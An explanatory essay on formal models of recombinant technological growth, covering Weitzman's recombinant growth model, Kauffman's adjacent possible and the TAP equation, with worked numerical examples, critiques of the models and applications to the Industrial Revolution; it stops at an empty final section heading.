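# Recombinant growth, the adjacent possible and formal models of the technology tree

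## The basic ideas of combination, dependence and depth

Recombinant growth is growth in which people make new technologies by combining existing ones, and the new technologies can then be combined in turn. A standard example is Gutenberg's printing press, which drew on movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and a wine press (Jones 2022, *Recipes and Economic Growth*). Economists, biologists and physicists have modeled the process mathematically, and their models differ widely on its speed. Some produce steady exponential growth, some produce a long quiet period and then an explosion, and in some the process slows down.

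The idea of combination is older than the formal models. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter built a theory of economic development on "new combinations" in a book first published in 1911, as Kurz notes in *Schumpeter's New Combinations* (2012). The American economist Paul Romer later did much to add arithmetic to the idea. He wrote in Econlib's *Compound Rates of Growth* that possibilities "do not merely add up; they multiply".

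### From the triode to radio and the computer

*What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, by the economist W. Brian Arthur, traces how the triode vacuum tube led to broadcasting. In the early 1900s the American inventor Lee de Forest was looking for a better detector of radio signals and added a third electrode to a diode, a vacuum tube with two. He hoped that the new tube, the triode, would amplify weak signals, but by itself it did not. In 1911 and 1912 several engineers, including de Forest, combined the triode with other circuit parts to make a working amplifier. By slightly rearranging the amplifier's coils, capacitors and resistors, they got the oscillator, a circuit that generates radio waves of a single frequency. Oscillators combined with other standard parts made modern transmitters and receivers possible, and these in turn made broadcasting possible.

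The same tube, the triode, started a second line of technologies. A small voltage on its grid can open or close a circuit, so engineers could use it as a relay, an electrically controlled switch. They wired relays together to make simple logic circuits, then wired logic circuits together to make early computers. The development from triode to early computers took about four decades.

A *component* is an existing idea, device or substance that someone can use to make a new one. A *combination* is a set of components put together as a candidate for a new technology, whether or not it works. The triode began as a combination of a diode and an electrode, and later became a component itself. Growth is recombinant when combinations become components in this way.

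A technology's components include the tools and methods needed to make it, as well as the parts inside it. A jet engine contains no machine tools, but nobody could have built one without them. A mould makes penicillin naturally, but Arthur points out that turning it into a usable drug depended on existing methods for isolating, purifying, producing and delivering it. He concedes that which of these count as penicillin's "parents" is partly a matter of taste. Any count of what a technology depends on is therefore partly subjective too.

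Some inventions use components that nobody had used before. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, broke patented anti-allergic drugs down into functional groups, the standard clusters of atoms that give a molecule its properties. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79% were new combinations of groups already in use, and 13% contained a group that no earlier drug in the data had. These figures cover only one class of drugs, though one whose components are unusually easy to measure.

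Later inventors have much less work to do when they can treat a finished combination as a single part. Fink and Teimouri (2019) illustrate this with GPS in *The mathematical structure of innovation*. An engineer who already has atomic clocks, satellites and receivers needs to combine only those three things, but the same system has at least 13 parts when broken down into more primitive ones.

Fink and Teimouri also tested when it is useful to turn a set of components into a single new component. They treated three kinds of product as technologies: 38,970 English words made from 26 letters, 56,498 recipes made from 381 ingredients, and 1,363 therapies made from 901 drugs. For each set of letters, ingredients or drugs that occurs in one of these products, they calculated whether making it a single component would raise the average number of products that a person could make from a random handful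 of components. In cooking, only 9,839 of 65 million sets passed this test; among the drugs, 1,381 of 3,130 did. Between 97% and 99% of the sets that passed were complete products rather than fragments of products. Fink and Teimouri take this as confirmation of Arthur's picture, but it is weaker confirmation than the high percentages make it seem, because a complete product that has become a component can be obtained in a single draw, which by itself raises the count in a way that a fragment cannot.

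### Counting the combinations

Suppose there are n components. Each can pair with n − 1 others, and this way of counting meets every pair twice, so the number of pairs is n(n − 1)/2. If a combination may have any number of members, then each component is either in or out. That is two choices for each of n components, or 2ⁿ subsets in all. (The total includes the empty set and the n single components, which hardly matter once n is large.)

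| Components | Pairs | Sets of three | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 266 | 35,245 | 3,101,560 | about 1.2 × 10⁸⁰ |

The figure in the bottom right corner is about equal to the number of atoms in the observable universe, as the economist Matt Clancy points out in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*. An eleventh component adds ten pairs to the 45 in the first row, but it doubles the number of subsets. Much of the disagreement between models starts with whether the modeller counts pairs or subsets.

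Combinations are easy to miscount. Romer put the number of ways to choose four out of roughly a hundred chemical elements at 100 × 99 × 98 × 97, or 94 million, which counts each order of picking the same four elements as a different choice. Any four elements can be picked in 24 orders, so there are only about 3.9 million distinct sets.

Even a correct count of combinations is a poor measure of opportunity. Most combinations are useless. Jones recalls that when Romer presented such numbers at a seminar, the economist George Akerlof is supposed to have asked whether most of the combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream". The count can also be too low, because one combination may yield several technologies. Fink and Teimouri, like most modellers, ignore order and repetition, so "dad" and "add" come from the same combination of two letters. Engineers can likewise wire the same coils, capacitors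 and triodes together in several ways to make devices that do different jobs.

### The adjacent possible and the round

Only part of this space is within reach at any given time, and the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman named that part the *adjacent possible*. In *The Nonergodic Universe*, a chapter of the book *Investigations* (2000), he starts from all the kinds of organic molecule that exist on or near the Earth. The adjacent possible is every kind that does not exist there yet but that a single reaction could make from those that do. Once some of these molecules form, they can react too, which creates a new adjacent possible. In *Kauffman's Law* (2004), he extends the idea to technology, where the adjacent possible is everything that people can make in one step from what already exists. The oscillator entered it when the amplifier worked, but the computer did not, because there were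 no logic circuits to build it from.

In chemistry one step is one reaction, but a modeller of technology has to choose what counts as a step. GPS, for example, has 13 primitive parts. If inventors can join only two things at a time, each step can at most double the number of parts in an object. Three steps then give at most eight parts and four give at most sixteen, so GPS is at least four steps away. If inventors can join any number of things at once, GPS is one step away. In principle, a computer is then also one step away from a heap of triodes and wire, though nobody would find it that way.

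A *round* is one cycle of making and testing combinations, and the successful ones become components for the next cycle. Clancy gives an example with pairs, in which 1% of pairs are useful. The initial 100 ideas form 4,950 pairs. The first round yields 49 new ideas, rounding down, which brings the stock to 149. These form 11,026 pairs, of which researchers have already tried 4,950. The remaining 6,076 yield 61 more ideas, which brings the stock to 210.

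Each of those 6,076 pairs includes at least one idea that the first round produced. *Research effort* means the people, machines and money available to make and test combinations. With enough of it, researchers could test all 6,076 pairs at the same time, but they could not test any of them before the first round had produced the new ideas it contains.

### Why "tree" is a loose word

A *technology tree* is a network showing which technologies need which earlier ones. The term comes from games, first the 1980 board game *Civilization* and then Sid Meier's 1991 computer game, which had far more players and in which some advances stay locked until the player has acquired others. The writer and programmer Étienne Fortier-Dubois has been drawing a tree of real inventions, which he describes in *The Universal Tech Tree* in Asterisk. More precisely, a technology tree is a directed acyclic graph,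 meaning that every link runs from an earlier technology to a later one and no path along the links returns to its starting point.

In a true tree each item has at most one parent, so 1,550 technologies could have no more than 1,549 links. Fortier-Dubois had recorded about 1,550 technologies and more than 1,700 links, with many links still to add, so some technologies must have more than one parent. The punch card, for instance, descends from both paper and musical organs. Open Culture's *A Visualization of the History of Technology* (2025) gives the example of the smartphone, which in its familiar form drew on chemically strengthened glass, the multi-touch screen and the camera phone.

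Several routes can also lead to the same technology. In *An Experiment in Evolution*, Arthur describes a simulation in which a computer built logic circuits from simpler ones. Different runs often produced the same function from different building blocks. Arthur compares this to the history of metalworking, where people make many of the same tools from bronze or iron, depending on which metal comes first.

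"B needs A" can mean that B requires A along with other things, as a punch card needs both paper and the mechanism from the organ, or that A is one of several alternatives, as a blade needs bronze or iron. Both cases look the same in an ordinary arrow diagram. Kauffman's diagram of chemical reactions separates them by giving each reaction its own box, with lines running in from all the ingredients and out to the products. Two boxes that lead to the same product show alternative ways to make it.

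Records of real inventions add further ambiguity because many of their links show influence, which need not mean dependence. Fortier-Dubois traces the movie camera back through a French astronomer's "photographic revolver" of 1874 to Samuel Colt's handgun. This history is very likely correct, but it doesn't show that cinema required the revolver.

### Size and depth

The size of a technology tree is the number of technologies in it. Size represents the total work, apart from work on failed combinations, which the finished tree leaves out. *Dependency depth* is the length of the longest chain of technologies in which each needs the one before. If several routes lead to a technology, the one whose longest chain is shortest determines its depth, because inventors are free to take it.

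Six of Arthur's technologies show the difference between size and depth. If we take the diode and the standard circuit parts as given, the triode comes first. It leads to the amplifier and the relay. The amplifier leads to the oscillator, which leads to the radio transmitter, and the relay leads to the logic circuit. The size is six because there are six technologies. The depth is four because the longest chain, from triode to amplifier to oscillator to transmitter, contains four of them.

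Suppose each technology takes one team one year. A single team needs six years. Two teams need four, because neither branch can start until the triode is made in the first year. One team then takes the radio branch while the other takes the switching branch and finishes a year early. A third team would have nothing to do. If the six technologies were unrelated and each made directly from existing parts, the size would still be six but the depth would be one, and six teams would finish in a year. If they formed a single chain, the work would take six years however many teams there were.

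A large set of possible combinations need not have much depth. Romer allowed about 3,500 different sets of proportions for each choice of four elements, and estimated that laboratories testing a thousand recipes a day would need nearly a million years to try them all. Counting each set of four elements only once, whatever their order, reduces the total to about 14 billion recipes and the time to some 37,000 years. Every recipe is a mixture of elements that chemists already have, so none depends on another being discovered first, and laboratories with a million times the capacity could test them all in two weeks.

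This raises two questions about each model: what does it predict if research effort is abundant enough to test every combination as soon as its components exist, and what then determines the pace of progress?

An invention can be delayed because nobody tries the right combination or because a necessary technology does not yet exist. The hourglass is probably an example of the first kind of delay. Craftsmen in the Middle East were blowing glass about 2,000 years ago, but Fortier-Dubois finds no hourglass before the fourteenth century, and the earliest evidence is an Italian painting of 1338. The hourglass was therefore probably in the adjacent possible for some 1,300 years before anyone made one, and more people experimenting with glass might have produced it centuries earlier. Weather forecasting is an example of the second kind. Before the telegraph, weather reports travelled more slowly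 than the weather itself, so more forecasters would not have helped unless the telegraph was invented first.

The formal models differ in which of these delays they include. The TAP equation, which Kauffman and co-authors use to describe growth in the number of existing things, gives every combination some chance of yielding a new thing and has no term for research effort. Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) places the ultimate limit on growth in people's capacity to turn an abundance of possible ideas into usable ones.

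## Weitzman's recombinant growth model

Economists who model growth through ideas use a knowledge production function, a formula that converts research effort into new knowledge. Tsur and Zemel (2006) note in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth* that economists before Weitzman generally got steady growth by restricting this function. Weitzman wanted to derive the function from a description of how people get new ideas. He took his analogy from agricultural research stations, where breeders cross existing plant varieties to get better ones. His industrial example, according to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, was Edison's search for a light-bulb filament. Edison combined thousands of materials with the rest of the lamp before one worked.

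### The success function

Weitzman's equations, which Privileggi (2010) restates in *On the Transition Dynamics in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models*, divide time into periods. If A is the number of usable ideas in a period and people combine ideas two at a time, the number of new pairs, H, is A(A − 1)/2 minus the number of pairs in the previous period.

Researchers spend a total of J on the new pairs, or J/H on each. The *success function*, π, turns this spending per pair into the probability that the pair yields a usable idea. (The symbol has nothing to do with circles.) The number of new usable ideas in the period is then

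ΔA = H × π(J/H).

The function can take many forms, but it must meet a few conditions. With no spending, a pair never succeeds, so π(0) = 0. Spending more on a pair raises its chance of success, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before, and the probability cannot exceed one.

A made-up function that meets these conditions is π(x) = x/(100 + x), where x is the spending per pair in millions of dollars. A pair that gets $1 million has about a 1% chance of success, and a pair that gets $100 million has a 50% chance. If researchers have $1 billion to spend and only ten new pairs, each pair gets $100 million and the expected result is five usable ideas. With 100 pairs the same budget yields 9.1 ideas, with 1,000 pairs it yields 9.9, and with 10,000 pairs it yields 9.99. The first extra pairs help a great deal because they let researchers move money away from pairs that already had a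 lot, but after that, more pairs make almost no difference.

This happens with any function of this kind. When spending per pair is very small, the curve is close to a straight line through zero, so π(x) is approximately π′(0)x, where π′(0) is the slope of the curve at zero. The number of new ideas is then approximately H × π′(0) × J/H. The H cancels, which leaves

ΔA ≈ π′(0) × J.

New ideas are now proportional to research spending, and each costs 1/π′(0), which is $100 million in the example.

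### The long-run growth rate

The money for research comes from the economy's output, which depends on ideas. Output, Y, is a function F of capital, K, and the product of labour, L, and the stock of ideas. Doubling both capital and the stock of ideas doubles output. Weitzman assumes that society spends a fixed share of output, s, on research and invests another fixed share, s_K, in capital.

Once untested pairs are plentiful, the stock of ideas rises by π′(0)sY in each period and capital rises by s_K Y. Suppose that ideas, capital and output all grow at the same rate, g. Then A must equal π′(0)sY/g and K must equal s_K Y/g. Putting both into the formula for output and cancelling Y gives

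g = F(s_K, π′(0)sL).

Everything on the right-hand side is constant, so the economy grows exponentially. If society doubles the shares of output it puts into research and capital, the growth rate doubles. The number of possible pairs does not appear in the formula, and Jones objects that combinatorics therefore plays no real part in Weitzman's growth rate. Privileggi shows that combining ideas in threes instead of twos changes the path by which an economy approaches steady growth, but not the final rate.

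### Testing every pair

The model behaves very differently if research effort is abundant. Researchers can then test every new pair as soon as it exists, and the probability of success stays at its maximum. The table continues the earlier example, with a maximum of 1% and an initial stock of 100 ideas. It rounds to whole ideas and adds what each round would cost at $1 million a test.

| Round | Ideas at the start | New pairs to test | Usable ideas found | Cost at $1 million a test |
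|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 | $5 billion |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 61 | $6 billion |
| 3 | 210 | 10,919 | 109 | $11 billion |
| 4 | 319 | 28,776 | 288 | $29 billion |
| 5 | 607 | 133,200 | 1,332 | $133 billion |
| 6 | 1,939 | 1,694,970 | 16,950 | $1.7 trillion |
| 7 | 18,889 | 176,508,825 | 1,765,088 | $177 trillion |

The stock grows by about half in each of the first three rounds, which looks like ordinary exponential growth, but it grows more than ninetyfold in the seventh.

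Weitzman proved a lemma about this process. As Privileggi summarises it, the stock of ideas has the potential to grow at an ever-increasing rate. However, the process stalls if the initial number of ideas is below a certain threshold. The threshold derived here is a new calculation and does not come from Weitzman's paper.

Researchers test each pair only once. By the end of a round they have tested every pair that existed when the round began, and a fixed share p of those pairs has worked. If the initial stock was A₀ and the stock at the start of the round was A, then the stock at the end is

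A₀ + pA(A − 1)/2.

Growth stops if this equals A, because the round has then added nothing. This condition is a quadratic equation in A, with a real solution only if A₀ is no larger than (1 + p/2)²/(2p). At p = 1% this limit is 50.5, so a stock that starts with 50 ideas or fewer eventually stops growing, and a larger one grows without limit. A stock of 40 initial ideas levels off at about 55, and a stock of 50 at about 90.

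The reason is that a new idea can pair with every idea already in the stock. If 1% of pairs work, an idea that joins a stock of 60 leads to only 0.6 further ideas on average, while one that joins a stock of 200 leads to two. The balance tips at about 100. A small initial stock gets an early boost from its own untested pairs, and the question is whether this boost carries it past 100 before it fades. Starting from 51 ideas, it only just does. The stock is still only about 124 after fifty rounds, and then passes 1,000 in the sixty-first. (These figures are averages that allow fractions of an idea. In practice luck would blur the threshold.)

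The threshold number of ideas is roughly one divided by twice the share of pairs that are usable. If one pair in a thousand works, the process needs about 500 ideas to take off. A society just below the threshold and one just above it would look much the same for a long time.

### When money runs short

The last column of the table shows where research effort starts to matter. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* uses the same price of $1 million a test and compares the total cost with US output, which was $21 trillion in 2020. The country could easily pay for the first five rounds. The sixth would cost about 8% of a year's output, and the seventh more than eight times a year's output.

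Up to the sixth round, growth is idea-limited, because researchers test every pair and then wait for new ones. From the seventh round, it is effort-limited, because there are far more pairs than anyone can afford to test. At $1 million a test and a 1% success rate, each usable idea costs $100 million on average. If each existing idea supports $100 million of output a year and society spends 2% of output on research, its output funds $2 million of research a year. Fifty ideas together then fund one new idea a year, so the stock grows by 2% a year. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* compares this to an animal population with plenty of food, which grows at a constant rate because each animal has a fixed number of young.

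The switch lets Weitzman's model explain two facts. He commented in passing that a long period of slow growth followed by an explosion seems to fit the long history of innovation. Yet income per person has grown at a remarkably steady rate over the past century, as the effort-limited phase predicts.

### Choosing how much to spend on research

Weitzman took the share of output that goes to research as given. Tsur and Zemel asked how much a society should spend on research to maximise its people's wellbeing over time. In their version, a regulator taxes households to pay for research, and everyone can use the resulting ideas for free.

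The regulator compares what an extra dollar earns when it buys capital with what it earns when it buys knowledge. For any stock of ideas, the two returns are equal at one amount of capital. These points form a line that Tsur and Zemel call the turnpike. An economy with less capital than this should build up its capital before doing any research. An economy with more should spend its entire income on research and live off its capital in the meantime. Once a growing economy reaches the turnpike, it stays there. The share of income it spends on research eventually becomes constant, so Weitzman's fixed share is the best policy in the long run, though it may be a poor one early on.

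The long-run growth rate along the turnpike is

g = (r − ρ)/σ.

Here r is the long-run return on capital, ρ is the rate at which people discount future wellbeing, and σ measures how much they dislike changes in their consumption over time. Growth can last only if r is larger than ρ. The return r is higher when ideas are cheaper, since each new idea makes capital more productive.

Suppose that r is 5%, ρ is 1% and σ is 2, and that capital accounts for a third of output in the standard Cobb–Douglas production function. The economy then grows at 2% a year. Tsur and Zemel's formulas imply that it should spend about 13% of its income on new capital and 27% on research. No country spends anywhere near 27% of its income on R&D. Either countries invest much too little in research, or "knowledge" in the model covers much that nobody records as R&D, such as education and learning on the job.

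Even an economy that meets the growth condition can fail to grow if it starts out too poor. Tsur and Zemel show that for each initial stock of ideas there is a minimum amount of capital, possibly zero, below which research never becomes worthwhile and the economy stagnates. Outside capital could rescue such an economy. It would have no lasting effect on one in which r is below ρ, a condition that Tsur and Zemel suggest may result from corruption, excessive bureaucracy or weak property rights.

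This minimum is different from the threshold of about 50 ideas. An economy below the minimum still has useful pairs to test, but testing them is not worth the cost. A stock that starts below 50 ideas runs out of useful pairs even when testing is free.

Privileggi and Ramello (2008), in *IPRs, Knowledge Production, and Endogenous Growth*, replaced the competing research firms with a monopolist that owns the intellectual property rights to new knowledge. Under some conditions the economy ends up on the same long-run growth path as under competition; otherwise it stagnates. At any stock of knowledge, new knowledge costs society more under the monopolist, which affects how the economy reaches the growth path and how much capital it needs at the start.

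### Does the usable share stay constant?

In all these versions, spending a given amount on a pair of ideas gives the same chance of success however many ideas already exist. But *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* suggests that combining ideas may get harder, because later ideas are themselves large hierarchies of earlier ones, or easier, because people may invent tools such as artificial intelligence that help them find the combinations that work. According to the essay, Weitzman considered both possibilities and found that growth can stop if combining gets harder and ideas are important enough to progress, and can become infinite if combining gets easier. Growth stays exponential in some intermediate cases, but Weitzman could not say which case applies to the real world.

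Tsur and Zemel's formulas show how growth could halt. In the Cobb–Douglas example, the return on capital, r, falls as ideas become more expensive. If the cost of an idea rose about elevenfold and stayed there, r would drop from 5% to 1%, the same as ρ, and growth would stop.

A gradual change in the usable share also matters. Suppose that the share halves whenever the number of ideas doubles, and that each test still costs $1 million. The cost of a usable idea then doubles with the stock. If output also doubles with the stock, society can afford only as many new ideas each year as before. Growth that starts at 2% a year falls to 1% after the first doubling and 0.5% after the second. Suppose instead that the cost of an idea falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the stock, so that it halves when the stock quadruples. An economy that starts out growing at 2% a year would then reach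 blow-up, with an infinite stock of ideas, after 100 years.

With unlimited effort, the same decline in the usable share slows growth less. Each new idea forms more pairs as the stock grows, but each pair is less likely to work, so a new idea leads to about the same number of further ideas however large the stock is. If that number is above one, the stock grows exponentially, though it no longer explodes. Weitzman's steady growth is more fragile than the explosion that comes before it, because any lasting fall in the share towards zero ends exponential growth when tests cost money, while only a fairly steep fall does so when they are free.

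There is little evidence on which way the share moves. Fink and Teimouri's data on medicine give a rough idea of its size. Even if all 1,363 therapies were pairs, they would make up only about a third of 1% of the 405,450 pairs that the 901 drugs can form. But the data cover only one point in time and miss useful pairs that nobody has tried. A proper test would need a record of both failed and successful combinations over a period in which the number of components grew. More broadly, according to *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025), the empirical support for the view that breakthroughs come from recombining diverse ideas is limited and in many cases inconclusive.

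More recent models make the success rate depend on what researchers choose to combine. In *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a model of recombination and AI, firms choose how far apart the ideas they combine are, and their chance of success depends on that distance. In the model's steady state, all firms choose the same distance and so have the same success rate. That rate could change if a new technology changed the best distance.

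### Unlimited effort and the length of a round

If the usable share stays constant and research effort is unlimited, the growth in the table continues. For a large stock, the number of ideas after each round is approximately pA²/2. Squaring a number doubles its logarithm, so the logarithm of the stock roughly doubles each round, as does its number of digits. The seventh round ends with about 1.8 million ideas, the eighth with 16 billion and the ninth with more than a billion billion. After twelve rounds there would be more ideas than atoms in the observable universe. No real economy could get that far, so something other than the supply of combinations would have to stop the process within a dozen rounds.

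The resulting technology tree is enormous but shallow. Every new pair includes at least one idea from the previous round, so an idea from the twelfth round has a dependency depth of twelve. Since each step joins only two ideas, that idea contains at most 2^12 = 4,096 original components, counting repeats.

Those twelve rounds have to happen in order, so they take twelve weeks if each round takes a week, and 120 years if each takes ten years, as it might when new ideas need long trials before anyone can build on them. If 10% of pairs were usable instead of 1%, the stock would pass the number of atoms in the universe after seven rounds instead of twelve, because it would skip most of the slow early period. After that period, a higher success rate saves almost no time, while halving the length of a round always halves the time that remains.

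Weitzman uses the round as his unit of time, and his equations do not determine how long it lasts. Tsur and Zemel rewrote the model in continuous time, so that a new idea can be combined with others as soon as it is discovered. In their equations the stock of ideas grows at a rate equal to research spending divided by the cost of an idea, so at any given stock a millionfold increase in spending makes discovery a million times faster. That may be a reasonable approximation when money is scarce and researchers have a long queue of untested pairs. With unlimited effort there is no queue, and discovery is limited by the time it takes to make, test and learn to use one idea before combining it with another.

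## Kauffman's adjacent possible and the TAP equation

In chemistry the adjacent possible is fairly well defined, because a molecule either is or is not one reaction away from those that already exist. Kauffman makes a stronger claim about living things and economies, which is that nobody can list in advance what will become possible. Physicists usually start from a fixed set of states, such as all the positions and speeds that the molecules of a gas could have. *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the adjacent possible is different because each new thing creates further possibilities.

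When de Forest made the triode to detect radio signals, for example, anyone listing its possible uses would probably have left out computer logic. Felin and Singell, in *Technology*, add that components are as hard to list in advance as combinations. Until someone saw that a triode could act as a switch, nobody would have counted it among the components of a computer.

Kauffman and several co-authors nevertheless wrote a formula for the growth in the number of existing things, called the TAP equation after the theory of the adjacent possible. According to a critique by the economist Arthur Diamond, *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps* (2026), Kauffman and the economist Roger Koppl applied the adjacent possible to economic goods in 2015 and published the equation with other co-authors in 2018.

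### The equation

Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, write it as

Mₜ₊₁ = (1 − μ)Mₜ + Σ αᵢ C(Mₜ, i).

Mₜ is the number of things that exist at step t. A fixed share of them, μ, disappears at each step, so (1 − μ)Mₜ survive. C(Mₜ, i) is the number of different sets of i things in the stock, and αᵢ is the chance that a set of that size yields something new. Σ sums the products αᵢC(Mₜ, i) over every set size, from pairs to the whole stock.

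Suppose there are ten things and 2% disappear in each step. If 1% of the 45 pairs and 0.1% of the 120 sets of three produce a new thing, and larger sets never do, the stock after one step is 9.8 + 0.45 + 0.12, or 10.37.

The stock of things grows fastest when every combination works and nothing disappears. Two things form one pair, bringing the stock to 3. Three things form three pairs and one set of three, bringing it to 7. Seven things form 120 combinations, bringing it to 127. The next number is 2¹²⁷ − 1, or about 10³⁸, and the one after that has more than 10³⁷ digits. In Weitzman's model with free testing, the number of digits roughly doubles each round. In the TAP equation, the stock becomes an exponent, so a stock of M grows in one round to a number with about 0.3M digits.

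This sequence counts some things more than once, because the original pair yields a "new" thing at every step. Cortês and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the combinations from earlier steps. The corrected sequence is 2, 3, 6, 59 and about 6 × 10¹⁷, which grows almost as explosively.

### How long the quiet period lasts

If most combinations fail, growth stays slow for a long time before it explodes. Cortês and colleagues ran the equation with the same chance of success for sets of every size and counted the steps until the stock passed ten billion.

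| Initial stock | Chance of success | Share lost per step | Steps to blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1% | 0 | 85 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0 | 7,800 |
| 10 | 1% | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.1% | 94 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.4% | 167 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.4999% | 686 |
| 2 | 1% | 1% | never |

The explosion comes suddenly because one extra thing at least doubles the number of combinations. With a 1% chance of success, two things form one combination and need 100 steps on average to produce a third thing. Three things form four combinations and need 25 steps, and four things form eleven and need nine. All the waits, infinitely many of them, add up to only about 141 steps. (The figure in the table is lower because the equation lets fractions of a thing take part in combinations.)

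Losses rarely make much difference. With two things and a 1% chance of success, the stock dwindles to nothing only if the loss rate exceeds a critical value of 0.5% per step. At lower rates the stock explodes, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of things that disappear. Even a rate within a five-thousandth of the critical value delays the explosion only from 85 steps to 686.

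The equation also gives every combination a new chance at each step, even if it has failed before. In Weitzman's model, researchers test each pair only once. If people tested each set once and 1% of sets worked, a stock of two things would never grow beyond about 2.01. It would need to start with at least six things to take off, or 13 if only 0.01% of sets worked. (These thresholds are new calculations, not from Cortês and colleagues.) Some retrying is realistic, since better tools can rescue an old failure. But with endless retrying, every combination eventually succeeds, however unpromising, so the stock always takes off when nothing disappears.

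### Larger combinations and single things

Combining many things is presumably harder than combining few, so Cortês and colleagues also divide the chance of success by a constant, a, for each thing beyond the first. If every combination succeeds at a = 1, then at a = 100 a pair has a 1% chance and a set of three has a 0.01% chance. Starting from two things, blow-up takes 18 steps at a = 10, 144 at a = 100 and 1,392 at a = 1,000. The penalty delays blow-up roughly in proportion to a but does not prevent it.

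Pairs produce nearly all the new items until the end. If larger sets never succeeded, the continuous form of the equation would take 1,386 steps to blow up at a = 1,000, almost the same as the full equation. Larger sets make the explosion steeper but have little effect on when it happens.

Another variant, the two-scale equation, lets people improve single things without combining them, as when a toymaker fixes a fault in last year's model. These improvements add a fixed percentage to the stock at each step. In one run, improvement adds 1% per step and only one combination in a million succeeds. The stock grows exponentially for about 210 steps, reaching about 17 things, and then explodes. Cortês and colleagues found that the exponential phase gives essentially no warning of the explosion. A long record of steady growth is therefore weak evidence against this version of the model.

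### Adding chance

Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, built a random version of the TAP model. In any short interval, each set of things has a small probability of yielding a new thing, and each existing thing has a small probability of disappearing. They studied a case starting with ten things, in which each pair had a 0.01% chance of yielding a new thing per unit of time, each set of three had a hundredth of that chance, and so on. If nothing disappears, blow-up takes 242 units of time on average, with a standard deviation of 12, about 5% of the mean.

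Luck matters far more when things can disappear. Steel and colleagues proved that the stock then either explodes or dies out. In their ten simulations with a 1% loss rate, seven stocks exploded and three died out. People also modified single things at a rate of 1%, which exactly balanced the losses, so a small stock drifted up or down by chance. Once a stock reached about 100 things, it soon exploded.

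### The Industrial Revolution

Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, propose that the Industrial Revolution needed none of the special causes historians have offered, such as English institutions, Calvinism and new respect for commerce. They argue that people have tinkered with existing goods and combined them for at least 200,000 years, and that this process, with unchanging odds of success, was bound to produce a long stagnation and then a takeoff. They consider it largely an accident that the takeoff began in England around 1800.

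They tested this on world output from AD 1 to 2015. The TAP equation generates the number of distinct goods, M, which then serves as the level of technology in a Cobb–Douglas production function:

Y = M × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3).

Here K is capital and L is population. A quarter of output goes into new capital each year, and 6% of the old capital wears out. With suitable values for the other parameters, the simulated curve follows world output reasonably well. *Explaining Technology* (2023), by Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues, gives a longer account of the theory, adds a test on US patents and calls the explosion inevitable.

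The fit shows that a takeoff does not logically require a change in the underlying process, but it is much weaker evidence that combination caused this particular takeoff. Koppl and colleagues took population from historical records, so the model was given the sharp rise in population that accounts for much of the rise in total output. The TAP equation has to explain only the rise in output per person, which they put at 11- to 17-fold. Under the production function, that rise requires the number of goods to grow only about five- to eightfold. Fifty goods in AD 1 would become perhaps 250 to 400 today, whereas Steel and colleagues write of a modern economy with billions.

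The printed parameters also do not seem to match the published curve. Koppl and colleagues allow sets of up to four goods and multiply the chances for all of them by a constant P of about 0.0006. With 50 goods at the start, the equation adds about 0.28 goods in the first step and explodes in fewer than 70 steps. If a step is a year, as the 6% depreciation rate suggests, the explosion would come in the first century AD. To delay it until about 1800, a step would have to last almost 30 years, or P would have to be almost 30 times smaller. The date of the takeoff depends on a number that nobody has measured independently.

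When sets of four drive growth, a model that fits the past this way also predicts that a stock that took 2,015 years to grow sixfold would become infinite roughly a decade later. Koppl and colleagues are wary of such extrapolation, and recall a 1960 article in *Science* that projected an infinite human population on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth instead began to slow around 1970.

In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) explain that such dates are unreliable because they depend heavily on where the data end. An estimate from population figures up to the year 800 would have put the blow-up 300 years ahead, while one from figures up to 1800 would have put it 30 years ahead.

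### Diamond's objections

Diamond calls the TAP equation an exercise in curve fitting. He objects, for example, to the limit of four goods per combination, which he considers unrealistic because even a pencil has five basic parts: wood, paint, graphite, a brass band and an eraser. This example is not very damaging. If people can first combine some parts into a component and then add the rest, a limit on each step does not limit the number of parts in the finished product.

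Diamond's suspicion that the limit on set size produces the long stagnation is more serious. It is correct for the values that Koppl and colleagues use, because their chance of success falls only slowly as sets get larger. Without the limit, 50 goods would yield about 30 million new ones in the first step. In the version by Steel and colleagues, the chance falls so steeply that the limit hardly matters. Simulations with the limit took about 250 units of time to explode, close to the 242 calculated without it.

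Diamond mainly objects that the model has no role for inventors, entrepreneurs or the institutions that help them. Fixed chances of success cannot explain why England industrialised before China, which had more technologies in the year 1000 and so more possible combinations. Nor can they explain why the economies of North and South Korea diverged dramatically after sharing the same language, culture and technologies until 1945.

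Koppl and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They accept that rulers who seize other people's goods discourage innovation, which they treat as lowering P, but they argue that a low P only delays the takeoff and cannot prevent it. Yet starting from two things, cutting the chance of success from 1% to 0.01% delays blow-up from 85 steps to 7,800. If good institutions raise the chance of success, they could determine in which century or country the takeoff happens, which is much of what historians of the Industrial Revolution want to explain. The takeoff is also certain only if the stock cannot shrink. When Steel and colleagues let things disappear, some stocks died out.

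Diamond also doubts that the number of goods measures technology well. The assembly line let Henry Ford make far more cars without adding to the variety of goods, and the iPhone replaced a phone, a music player and a camera with one device. These examples weaken the case for linking output to M in the production function, but they don't settle whether inventions arise by combination.

### Counting what nobody can list

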